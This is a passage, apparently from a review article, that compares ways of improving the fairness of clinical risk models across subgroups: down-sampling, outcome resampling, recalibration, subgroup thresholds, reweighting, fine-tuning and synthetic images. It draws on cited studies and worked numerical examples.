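The Equity method resamples by outcome within each group, so the evidence on outcome resampling applies to it more directly than to down-sampling by race alone. The largest comparison on clinical data is *Tipping the Balance*, in which Andersen and colleagues balanced patients with and without the outcome 1:1 by randomly discarding those without it, repeating those with it, or using SMOTE. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome (0 or 1), rose by 0.029 to 0.080, which means worse predictions.

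The correction formula explains most of the damage from discarding data. It predicts that the log-odds will be too high by a constant, which the developer can correct by adding log *s*, a negative number. The calibration intercept measures the correction needed in the test data. In five of the ten datasets, it is close to log *s*.

| Outcome and model | Outcome rate | log *s* | Calibration intercept after discarding | AUROC | Brier score |
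|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.027 → 0.184 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.034 → 0.155 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.089 → 0.212 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.098 → 0.183 |
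| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.144 → 0.216 |

An intercept of −3.42 means that the predicted odds of undiagnosed diabetes were about 30 times too high. But in the data on cardiovascular death, even the model trained on the original patients had an intercept of −3.30, so something other than resampling had distorted its predictions.

Discarding can also worsen ranking when cases are few. In those data, about 3% of the 5,636 people died, so balancing left only a few hundred people, and the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.65. Discarding clearly improved ranking in only one task, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. That dataset had 3.7 million measurements, and the Brier score still worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

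*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* found significantly higher AUROCs with resampling for most algorithms in a case study, but the models trained on resampled data also overestimated risk.

Andersen and colleagues conclude, in the version published in July 2026, that moving the threshold can usually reproduce the gains from resampling. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) supports this with an ovarian cancer example. At a threshold of 50%, a model trained on the original data missed about 70% of malignant tumours. Either resampling the data or lowering the threshold to the outcome rate of 19% reduced the FNR to 25–31%, with an FPR of 22–26%. But lowering the threshold did not change the predicted risks. After resampling, a doctor who took the risks at face value and referred women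 at 30% or above would have done more harm than good by the paper's measure.

### Recalibration and separate thresholds

A developer who wants to change a subgroup's error rates can therefore do so directly, without discarding any patients' data. Recalibration makes sense when the model's predicted risks are wrong for that subgroup. The simplest form adds a constant to the subgroup's log-odds so that the average predicted risk matches the observed outcome rate. If the model has been underestimating the minority's risk, recalibration will move more minority patients above the risk threshold, which stays the same for everyone. Estimating one constant takes far fewer patients than training a model. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, existing models predicted suicide attempts and deaths accurately in a new population after recalibration.

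More flexible forms of recalibration fit a curve that relates predicted to observed risks. Phelps and colleagues warn that Platt scaling, a popular version, can give wrong risk estimates after undersampling because it assumes a particular shape for that curve. They recommend fitting a flexible curve to the log-odds instead. When Liu applied Platt scaling to models trained with SMOTE on five public datasets, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 6.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Fitting the curve requires setting some patients aside, which can be a problem in a small subgroup.

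Separate thresholds suit cases where the predicted risks are right but the hospital wants different error rates. Mackin, Major and colleagues, in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, applied them by race and ethnicity in an asthma model and by insurance type in a readmission model. The results met all three of their criteria: gaps in the share of cases caught fell below five percentage points, accuracy dropped by less than 10%, and the number of alerts changed by less than 20%. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, had more mixed results with patients treated for opioid addiction. They tried reweighting, fairness constraints during training and adjusted thresholds, but narrowing one gap often raised error rates in another subgroup or reduced overall performance.

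Using a separate threshold for each subgroup would probably have worked as well as Equity resampling in the suicide data. The Blind model had an AUROC of 0.73 for Black patients. If we again assume bell-shaped log-odds, this implies an FNR of about 46% at an FPR of 22%. The Equity model had an FNR of 48% at the same FPR.

Recalibrating with a constant or changing the threshold cannot improve how the model ranks patients within a subgroup. If the model ranks minority patients poorly, lowering their threshold will catch more cases only by adding false alarms. Down-sampling could in principle improve this ranking by changing what the model learns about minority patients. To show this improvement, a study would need to find that the down-sampled model has a higher AUROC for the minority, or a lower FNR at the same FPR, than the model trained on everyone.

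## When does a subgroup's share of the training data matter?

A subgroup's share of the training data matters most when the subgroup is nearly absent, or when the model represents its patients very differently from other patients. In one large set of chest X-rays, changing the share of women or of non-White patients hardly affected accuracy, but changing the mix of X-ray views did affect it. Most of this evidence comes from experiments that replace majority patients with minority patients. Down-sampling adds no minority patients, so its benefits are likely to be smaller.

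### Replacing patients and discarding them

An allocation study fixes the size of the training set and varies each subgroup's share, or allocation. Suppose a hospital has the records of 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them from the minority subgroup.

| Training data | Majority | Minority | Total | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Allocation study, equal shares | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
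| Down-sampling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

Both procedures bring the minority's share to 50%, but the allocation study needs 4,000 more minority patients than the hospital has. Researchers usually avoid this shortage by choosing a total sample size small enough that either subgroup could fill it alone.

Down-sampling gives the same result as two steps. The hospital could first shrink its data to 2,000 patients in the original proportions, with 1,800 from the majority and 200 from the minority, and then swap 800 of the majority patients for 800 more minority patients. Shrinking the data usually makes predictions worse, while the swap may improve them for the minority. An allocation study measures only the effect of the swap. If such a study with 2,000 patients finds that the minority's share makes no difference, down-sampling loses data without any benefit.

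### A formula for subgroup error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling law, a formula for how a subgroup's error falls as the training data grow:

error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training patients from the subgroup and n is the number from all subgroups together.

- σ² × n_g^(−p) is the part of the error that only the subgroup's own patients can reduce.
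- τ² × n^(−q) is the part that any patient can reduce.
- δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for example because the records lack some important fact.

The exponents p and q determine how quickly the first two parts shrink as patients are added. If an exponent is 0.5, halving the corresponding part takes four times as many patients. All the constants can differ between subgroups.

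If each subgroup has its own model, patients from other subgroups contribute nothing to it, so τ² is zero. If subgroup is irrelevant to the outcome and the model reflects this, σ² is zero and the share makes no difference. Many clinical models fall between these two cases. For example, age and creatinine might have the same effects in everyone while baseline risk differs by subgroup. All patients then help estimate the shared effects, but only a subgroup's own patients help estimate its baseline risk.

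The table applies the law to the hospital above, with σ² = 1, τ² = 4, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 for both subgroups.

| Training data | Minority's error | Majority's error |
|---|---|---|
| Original (9,000 + 1,000) | 0.122 | 0.101 |
| Shrunk in the original proportions (1,800 + 200) | 0.210 | 0.163 |
| Down-sampled (1,000 + 1,000) | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Allocation study, equal shares (5,000 + 5,000) | 0.104 | 0.104 |

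Equal shares close the error gap in both of the last two rows. But the minority's error falls from 0.122 to 0.104 when minority patients replace majority ones, and rises to 0.171 when the hospital only discards majority patients. Down-sampling can never lower the minority's error under this law, whatever the constants, because it leaves the number of minority patients the same and reduces the total. The first part of the error therefore stays the same, and the second part grows, or stays at zero if τ² is zero.

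Under the law, small subgroups should get more than their natural share of the training data when the total is fixed. If the constants are equal across subgroups, average error over the whole population is lowest when each subgroup's share of the training data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 0.5, a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data. This result can help a hospital decide whom to recruit, but it doesn't justify discarding records the hospital already has.

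### The fit to skin lesions

Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets. The only medical one contains 11,952 photographs of skin lesions, which a neural network classified as malignant or benign. They compared patients aged 55 or over, who supplied 43% of the photographs, with younger patients. About 31% of the older patients' lesions were malignant, compared with 8% of the younger patients'. They measured error as 1 − AUROC.

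| Patients | σ² | p | τ² | q | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 or over | 0.61 | 0.20 | about 0 | no practical effect | about 0 |
| Under 55 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.30 | about 0 |

(The paper labels these constants σ and τ, but they are almost certainly already squared. Squaring them again would imply that another of its models predicted women's income bracket with an error below 1%.)

According to this fit, photographs of younger patients did not improve predictions for older patients, but photographs of older patients did improve predictions for younger ones. The training data contained about 4,090 photographs of older patients and 5,470 of younger patients. Down-sampling the younger patients to 4,090 would leave the older patients' AUROC at about 0.884 and lower the younger patients' from about 0.876 to 0.871. Doubling the number of older patients would cut their error by only 13%.

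In a separate experiment, the team held the total at 4,092 photographs and varied the older patients' share. The error over all patients rose sharply when that share fell below 20%, but barely changed across the middle of the range. In two non-medical datasets, predictions for subgroups with a very small share could be worse when the model had group membership as an input, probably because it had too few cases to learn what was specific to those subgroups. Clinical models that include race or sex may have the same problem.

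The fitted constants are imprecise, and Rolf and colleagues warn against taking them literally. They also tested whether a small pilot sample could be used to predict the best allocation for a larger dataset. From each of ten pilots of 5,000 reviews of books in two genres, they predicted the share of history reviews that would minimise error for the less accurately predicted genre in a dataset of 40,000. The predictions ranged from almost zero to 82%, while the best share found by direct search was 7%.

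### When extra data mislead the model

The law assumes that adding patients from any subgroup never makes predictions worse, so it leaves out the main way down-sampling could work, which is by reducing the bias from a majority that follows a different pattern.

Rolf and colleagues found an example of misleading data in the same skin archive. In a larger version of the dataset, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a study called SONIC, which contained only benign lesions. Many of its images also show coloured dots, which make them easy to recognise. Leaving out SONIC removed 44% of the training data but raised the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

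The team suggests that the difference in malignancy rates may partly explain the result. The network might also have learned to associate the dots with benign lesions, which would be useless for images without dots. The result shows that more data do not always help, but it is only indirect evidence for down-sampling by race or sex. SONIC differed from the other studies far more than men usually differ from women in a hospital's records, and the team removed a whole source instead of a random sample of one subgroup.

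### Chest X-rays of men and women

The best-known allocation study in medicine is *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They used the same number of cases of each disease for men and women, so changing the sex mix did not change the outcome rate. Many of the balancing studies in patient records lacked this safeguard.

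Networks trained on only one sex ranked patients of the other sex less well. Even when a subgroup supplied 25% of the images, its AUROC, averaged over the diseases, was significantly lower than when it supplied 50%. Raising its share from 50% to 100% did not significantly improve the AUROC. The results were similar with two other network designs and with CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays.

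Raising women's share of the training data above 50% did not improve the network's performance on women. If men's X-rays had taught the network patterns that were wrong for women, a network trained only on women should have outperformed the balanced one. Larrazabal and colleagues concluded instead that diverse training data help the network generalise. Every increase in women's share also increased the number of women, so their results support collecting more images of the scarcer sex. They did not test down-sampling, which would mean removing some of the men from a training set with 25% women without replacing them.

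Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias...?* but chose the images differently. Some patients in these collections have more than 80 X-rays, and one has 184, so a few people can dominate the training data. Weng and colleagues kept one image per patient, preferring an image that showed the disease, and trained models on datasets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women.

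For most combinations of disease and dataset, the network did not always perform better on the sex that supplied most of the training data, so unequal shares were not the only cause of the error gap. For pneumothorax (collapsed lung), men in the NIH data had the higher AUROC even when the network had trained only on women, whereas in CheXpert women had the higher AUROC. When the team trained a network on one collection and tested it on the other, a large gap appeared only on NIH test images, regardless of where the training images came from.

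These findings are compatible with those of Larrazabal and colleagues. A larger share of the training data can improve predictions for women without closing the gap if something else also makes those predictions less accurate. One theory was that breast tissue obscures the lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can make X-rays harder to read, even for radiologists. But when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of each image, the gap remained. The reversal between the two collections also counts against any explanation based on anatomy alone.

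Equal shares of the training data may not produce equal errors if prediction is harder in one subgroup. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) examine how this difference in difficulty interacts with under-representation in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*. According to Alloula and colleagues, the study found that unequal difficulty is why equal shares do not always give the fairest results.

Rolf and colleagues' law can illustrate the problem. With the constants used above and 10,000 patients, suppose δ is 0.06 in the harder subgroup and 0.05 in the easier one. If each subgroup makes up half the data, the errors are 0.114 and 0.104. Both errors would be 0.111 if the harder subgroup made up about 78% of the data. The harder subgroup's error would fall by 0.003 and the easier one's would rise by 0.007, so the gap would close mostly because predictions got worse for the easier subgroup.

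### Eleven allocations for each attribute

Alloula and colleagues (December 2025, since revised) compared many more attributes. They trained a starting model on a random sample, then continued training it on 11 datasets of equal size in which one subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The tasks included detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (22,353 images per dataset) and recognising malignant skin lesions (3,184 images per dataset). They also used online comments and handwritten digits.

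They measured balanced accuracy, which is one minus the average of the false negative rate and the false positive rate. They fitted a straight line to each subgroup's balanced accuracy against its share of the training data. The slope is the rise in balanced accuracy as the share goes from 0% to 100%, and it ranged from 0 to 14 percentage points. The table gives the average slope for the two subgroups in each comparison.

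| Attribute | All layers retrained | Only the final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Chest X-rays** | | |
| Frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Under or over 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| White or non-White | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Random split | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| **Skin images** | | |
| Source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Lesion on trunk or limbs | 8.2 | 1.0 |
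| Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Under or over 50 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Random split | −1.0 | −0.1 |

In the chest X-rays, the shares by sex and race made almost no difference. In the skin images, the share by sex mattered considerably more when the team retrained the whole network. This may be partly because the skin datasets were much smaller, since a smaller training set also made the chest X-ray model slightly more sensitive to shares. Random splits have a true slope of zero, but their measured slope in the skin images was −1.0, so a slope of one point there is not good evidence of an effect.

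Even with the larger slopes, realistic changes in a subgroup's share would bring modest gains. Raising women's share from 10% to 50% would add about 2.3 points to their accuracy in the skin data and 0.2 in the chest X-rays. If the hospital did this by down-sampling, it would have to subtract the harm of training on less data from that gain. The straight line probably understates the benefit for a subgroup that is almost absent, because log loss changed about twice as fast, on average, at the two ends of the range.

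The team also tried to fit Rolf and colleagues' law to the chest X-ray results, but the estimated constants were very unstable. For one sex, the estimate of τ was about 3,000, with a standard deviation of almost 14,000. Accuracy barely changed with the share of women, so the data contained almost no information about how much women's own images mattered.

### Three common explanations

Alloula and colleagues found that no subgroup characteristic they tested predicted sensitivity to the subgroup's share of the training data in all three real-world datasets. They tested scarcity in the original data, low model accuracy for the subgroup, and an outcome rate far from 50%. Developers often expect a larger share to help subgroups with any of these characteristics.

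| | Chest X-rays | Skin images | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup's share of the original data | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Starting model's accuracy | **0.52** | 0.06 | **0.93** |
| Imbalance in the outcome | −0.19 | 0.03 | **−0.95** |

The numbers are correlations with the slope of each subgroup's log loss, and those in bold are statistically significant. Scarcity, the usual reason for down-sampling, was not a significant predictor in any of the three datasets. The starting model's accuracy was a significant predictor in two of them. The skin data had only ten subgroups, so even a correlation of 0.6 there could be due to chance.

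### The latent separation hypothesis

A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the final layer uses these numbers to make the prediction. Alloula and colleagues propose that a subgroup's share matters when the network represents its members differently from other patients with the same outcome. If ill women have the same representations as ill men, and healthy women the same as healthy men, a rule learned from men will work equally well for women. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a similar argument that under-representation need not cause worse performance if measurements relate to outcomes in the same way across groups.

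The mathematical support is the limit described earlier, under which a subgroup's accuracy can change by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. Here ε is the largest allowed distance between the subgroups' representations among patients with the same outcome. The proof is short:

1. The final layer flags some representations and not others.
2. Because the distance is at most ε, the share of ill women whom the model flags is within ε of the share of all ill patients whom it flags. The same is true of healthy patients.
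3. The model's balanced accuracy for women is therefore within ε of its balanced accuracy for everyone.
4. This holds for both models under comparison. The difference between their accuracies for women can exceed the difference between their overall accuracies by at most ε for each model, or 2ε in total.

The proof assumes a yes-or-no outcome, the same test population and the same representation in both models, so only the final layer differs. It doesn't strictly cover retraining the whole network, which can change the representation, but the team found the distances changed little in practice.

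These steps don't depend on the size of the training data, so the limit also applies to down-sampling if the representation stays fixed. But the change in overall accuracy matters more with down-sampling. In the chest X-ray experiments, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points across runs because every training set was the same size. Down-sampling can discard most of the data and reduce accuracy for everyone. When the subgroups' representations are nearly identical, it provides almost no minority-specific benefit to offset that loss.

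The limit is often too loose to be useful. It allowed changes of up to 25 percentage points for most subgroups and more than 50 for those in the skin data, far above the changes the team observed. These figures are also not guaranteed limits, because the distances used to calculate them are too low. The team measured the distance separately for each number in the representation and averaged the results, but the distance between the full representations is at least as large as the largest of these.

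The experiments provide better support. Subgroups with more distinct representations were generally more sensitive to their share of the training data, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93 when the team retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch. A correlation of 0.33 is weak, accounting for only 11% of the variation.

The team tested whether separation causes the sensitivity to subgroup share by training a chest X-ray model to make the subgroups' representations more alike. The average accuracy slope for five attributes fell from 1.0 percentage points to zero, as expected if separation is the cause. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the model may have become less sensitive partly because it had lost useful information.

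Alloula and colleagues found the same pattern in two large radiology models that other developers had trained on more than a million images each. Balancing the additional training data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by X-ray view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about three points. They caution that their groups are coarse, so the lack of an effect for White and non-White patients does not rule out one for a particular ethnic group within the non-White category.

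### Adding patients from other hospitals

Tan and colleagues used a third design, in which the total amount of training data grows. In the experiment described earlier, they added one hospital's patients to another's, and a larger share of the data did not reliably raise a racial group's accuracy. They also tried adding only patients from the group they wanted to help. Neither the number of patients added nor their similarity to those already in the data reliably predicted the improvement.

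They also found no significant relationship between share and accuracy in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. They counted its elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources. One exception came from the multi-hospital eICU data, where a larger share predicted better accuracy for Black patients when the model was an LSTM, a neural network for measurements recorded over time. But at two of the hospitals with large improvements, Black patients made up under 2% of the records, or about six people in a test set of 400.

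The better predictor was mean discrepancy, the difference described earlier between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. When adding a hospital's data reduced this discrepancy for a minority group, the group's accuracy tended to rise. A large discrepancy guarantees low accuracy, but a small one does not guarantee high accuracy, because false alarms and missed cases cancel out when the discrepancy is calculated. A model that makes ten of each among 100 patients has a discrepancy of zero and an accuracy of 80%. A developer can also reduce the discrepancy by moving the decision threshold, without improving the ranking of patients or changing any group's share of the data.

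The choice of hospital seemed to matter more than the change in share. With logistic regression, adding the best available source raised accuracy for Black patients by an average of 4.2 percentage points, the median source raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Some of that range is due to chance, since the best and worst of a dozen results would differ even if every source were equally useful, especially when a test set includes few Black patients. Still, the small median gain suggests that adding patients from a hospital with different patients and practices often does little for a minority group.

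## Do reweighting, over-sampling or separate models work better than discarding patients?

Reweighting usually works better than discarding patients because it gives the minority the same influence without losing data. The main exception is when a model is flexible enough to fit every training patient perfectly, because the weights may then have no effect. Separate models often have too few patients to train on, although training on everyone first and then on the minority can reduce this problem. In the largest comparison on health records, no method reliably improved on ordinary training.

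### The hospital example with weights

In the earlier example, a hospital with 200 minority and 1,800 majority records wanted to estimate an average for its minority patients. To weight the subgroups equally, it would average each one separately and take the midpoint. The bias is 0.5*d*, the same as after down-sampling, but the majority's average now uses 1,800 records instead of 200:

variance after reweighting = ¼ × (1/200 + 1/1,800) = 0.0014

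variance after down-sampling = ¼ × (1/200 + 1/200) = 0.0025

At *d* = 0.08, the minority's error is as follows.

| Method | Minority's weight | Squared bias | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, unweighted | 10% | 0.0052 | 0.0005 | 0.0057 |
| Down-sampling | 50% | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 0.0041 |
| Equal subgroup weights | 50% | 0.0016 | 0.0014 | 0.0030 |
| Best possible weight | 58% | 0.0011 | 0.0018 | 0.0029 |
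| Minority records only | 100% | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

In this example, equal weights beat down-sampling at every value of *d*. They also beat both pooling and using the minority alone when *d* is between 0.04 and 0.12, whereas down-sampling does so only between 0.06 and 0.10. But however many majority records there were, the variance with equal weights could not fall below ¼ × 1/200, half the variance after down-sampling, because there would still be only 200 minority patients.

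Over-sampling gives almost the same result as equal weighting. Repeating every minority record nine times produces exactly the equal-weights estimate, and repeating randomly chosen records until the subgroups match raises the error only slightly, to 0.0031. A hospital could also down-sample many times and average the estimates. Each draw would use different majority patients, so the average would approach the equal-weights estimate.

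### When weights stop working

Reweighted training minimises a weighted sum of the model's errors on the training patients. If a model fits every training patient exactly, all the errors are zero, and multiplying the error for a minority patient by nine still gives zero. Changing the weights therefore gives no basis for choosing between models that fit perfectly.

*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* fits such models by choosing the smallest coefficients that reproduce every patient's recorded outcome. Reweighting patients has no effect because this rule doesn't use weights. Over-sampling has no effect either, because repeating a patient adds no new constraint on the coefficients. Discarding a patient removes a constraint, which can change the solution.

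In an example from *FairTune* (2023), a large neural network classified all the training images from the Papila dataset correctly, so it had no subgroup gap in training. A gap appeared only on new images, where performance fell more for one subgroup. Reweighting based on training errors has almost nothing to correct in such a network.

Earlier experiments on image classifiers had broadly similar results. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that discarding majority cases worked far better than upweighting minority cases in very large networks. They also found that making a network larger could harm the minority, but in more extensive experiments in 2021, Pham and colleagues found that larger networks either helped the worst group or left it no worse off. Idrissi and colleagues found no strong evidence that complicated methods beat simple reweighting or subsampling.

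Maity and colleagues recommend reweighting for models with fewer coefficients than patients. For very flexible models, they tested discarding patients against ordinary training only, and found that discarding works better when subgroups follow different patterns. Weights have no effect on a model of this kind that fits its training data perfectly, so discarding also works better than reweighting in that case.

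Reweighting still affects the many clinical models trained with early stopping or a penalty on large coefficients, so using a neural network is not in itself a reason to discard patients.

### Up-sampling and down-sampling in glaucoma

*MultiFair* compared over-sampling with down-sampling in neural networks that detect glaucoma from eye scans and, in one dataset, clinical notes. The team either repeated minority patients until every racial group matched the largest, or cut every group to the size of the smallest. Asian patients made up about 8% of the data, so cutting all three groups to their number would leave about a quarter of the training patients.

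| AUROC | Original data | Up-sampled | Down-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FairVision** | | | |
| Asian | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| Black | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| White | 0.860 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| **FairCLIP** | | | |
| Asian | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.936 |
| Black | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.876 |
| White | 0.913 | 0.893 | 0.885 |

Down-sampling raised Black patients' AUROC by about one point in one dataset and lowered it by more than three points in the other. Balancing by sex required discarding far fewer patients than balancing by race, because 43–44% of patients were men, but down-sampling still lowered the AUROC by about one point for both men and women in both datasets. Up-sampling gave a higher AUROC than down-sampling in eight of the ten comparisons by race and sex.

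However, the FairCLIP test set had only 158 Asian patients. The team balanced the test set too, by cutting the other groups to that number, which could by itself shift their AUROCs by a few points. The method also adjusts training to help subgroups with a low AUROC, so the results may not apply to a standard network.

### Four alternatives on health records

Besides testing the balanced batches described earlier, Pfohl and colleagues trained separate models, chose models by their performance in the worst-off subgroup, and tried five versions of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). DRO repeatedly measures how well the model does in each subgroup during training and gives more weight to the subgroups where it does worst.

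The table shows the main differences from ordinary training on everyone for predicting deaths in hospital at Stanford.

| Method | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Calibration error fell by about 0.3 percentage points at ages 18–29 and 30–44 | No consistent gain elsewhere |
| Choosing by the worst subgroup's AUROC | AUROC rose by 0.007 for women and 0.013 for patients of "Other" race or ethnicity | Overall calibration |
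| DRO | Calibration error fell by about 0.4 points at ages 75–89 | AUROC and calibration when balancing by age, especially for younger patients |

For predicting readmission, no method improved on ordinary training. For predicting deaths in intensive care, ordinary training did best overall and in each subgroup, with few exceptions. Chance may explain some of the isolated gains, as with the balanced batches.

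A shortage of cases probably limited the separate models. In the Stanford data, 2% of the 8,189 Black patients died, which left only about 100 deaths for training after the validation and test patients were set aside.

DRO could give the oldest patients extra weight simply because more of them died (about 4%, compared with 0.7% of the youngest). A model's average error tends to be larger where the outcome is more common, even when its predictions are as good as possible. The version of DRO that corrected for outcome rates did the least harm to younger patients, which supports this explanation.

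Training stopped when these networks no longer improved on held-out patients, so a perfect fit to the training data is unlikely to explain why balancing had so little effect. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more patients from the subgroup or recording more informative characteristics.

### Repeating one subgroup's cases

Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, reported much larger gains, but they also changed the outcome rate in the training data. To improve predictions for Black patients, for example, they repeated only the records of Black patients who had died and kept all the other records. They trained 20 neural networks with different numbers of repeats and used the best one for Black patients only.

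The models predicted deaths in hospital from 14,681 intensive-care records and deaths within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis from 199,000 records. The false negative rate (FNR) fell substantially in several subgroups.

| Patients and outcome | FNR, original model | FNR, repeated cases | FNR, extra weight on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 90 or over, death in hospital | 49% | 34% | Not reported |
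| Asian, death after breast cancer | 38% | 22% | 20% |
| Aged 40–49, death after breast cancer | 42% | 25% | 24% |

Repeating cases and weighting them had nearly the same effect, as in the hospital example. Models trained on only one subgroup's patients did worse than the original on almost every measure.

The article's main text does not report the new models' precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. It reports that balanced accuracy fell for patients under 30 because the model wrongly flagged more survivors. Elsewhere, balanced accuracy generally rose, but precision could still have fallen. Suppose 13% of patients die, the FNR falls from 38% to 22%, and the false positive rate (FPR) doubles from 7% to 14%. Balanced accuracy would rise from 77.5% to 82%, while precision would fall from about 57% to 45%.

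Much of the gain may have come from higher predicted risks for everyone in the subgroup, the effect described earlier for outcome resampling. After training, Afrose and colleagues recalibrated each model and set its threshold using all patients together. This would undo a similar rise in everyone's predicted risk, but not a rise confined to one subgroup. Indeed, giving extra weight to deaths in *every* subgroup barely changed the results for Asian patients or those in their forties.

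The model for Asian breast cancer patients also relied more on race, which was among its six most important inputs. In the intensive-care task, where race and age were not inputs, the model built for a subgroup identified the most deaths in only three of six subgroups, compared with five of six for breast cancer.

Afrose and colleagues argued that adjusting thresholds was not enough. For Black intensive-care patients, the repeated-cases model caught 163% more deaths than the original model with a threshold chosen for Black patients. Even if the repeated-cases model caught every death, the original model would have caught only 38% with that threshold, fewer than the 50% it caught with the shared threshold. They suggest that the validation data had too few patients to choose subgroup thresholds well. But they chose thresholds to maximise scores that combine several kinds of error, not to reach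 a particular FNR. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a lower threshold would have produced more false alarms than repeating cases did.

### Train on everyone, then on the subgroup

Fine-tuning is a compromise between pooled and separate models. Developers first train a model on everyone, then briefly continue training it on the subgroup's patients. In the hospital example, this starts from the average of all 2,000 records and moves it toward the minority's average. Moving a little over halfway gives the minority a weight of 58%, the best possible weight in the table, but moving too far loses the benefit of the majority's data.

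In a 2025 conference paper, *Using Under-Represented Subgroup Fine Tuning to Improve Fairness for Disease Prediction*, Wang, Bone and colleagues compared this approach with separate models and with resampling that evened out the subgroups' outcome rates. One dataset covered 304 people tested for heart disease, 97 of them women.

| Training method | Men's FNR | Women's FNR | Women's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
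| Ordinary | 33% | 14% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning | 21% | 23% | 84% |
| Resampling | 19% | 22% | 86% |
| Separate models | 27% | 23% | 75% |

Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap in false negative rates, but partly by raising the rate for women, the smaller subgroup, whose rate had started lower. The test set had only about 19 women, so one or two patients could account for much of the change.

The team's other test used artificial records modelled on US credit and Medicare data to predict dementia. Fine-tuning reduced the FNR for Asian patients, who made up less than 2% of the records, from 92% to 48%. Resampling and separate models each left it at about 70%. For White patients, fine-tuning lowered the FNR from 52% to 47%. When the records contained equal numbers from each racial group, the methods differed little in fairness. Fine-tuning therefore seems most promising for very small subgroups,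 but a test on artificial records can't show whether it works as well for real patients.

Studies of other data support the general idea of training first on a larger dataset. In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, pretraining on other ECGs generally improved predictions more for women than for men, and more for younger patients than for older ones. Without pretraining, the best model ranked women by risk somewhat less accurately than it ranked men, but with pretraining it ranked women more accurately. The paper suggests that women and younger patients benefited more because the pretraining data contained many normal ECGs and heart attacks were rarer in these groups.

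An imbalance in the pre-training data can also carry over into the final model. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compared two models pre-trained on eye images from different populations, one with 4% of patients over 70 and the other with 52%. When researchers adapted the models to detect diabetic eye disease by training only a simple final classifier, the model pre-trained on the younger population had an AUROC 0.073 higher than the other for patients under 40 and 0.047 lower for those over 70.

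### Adding synthetic images

Synthetic data could in principle enlarge a subgroup without repeating the same patients. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (July 2026), Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues trained an image generator to produce chest CT slices for a given sex, age group and COVID-19 status. They then trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 and scored them in ten subgroups defined by sex and age. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between predicted and true diagnoses, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

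| Training data | Mean score | Worst subgroup's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| Balanced subset of the real slices | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic slices together | 0.852 | 0.31 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic slices together | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices first, then 585 real ones | 0.805 | 0.524 |

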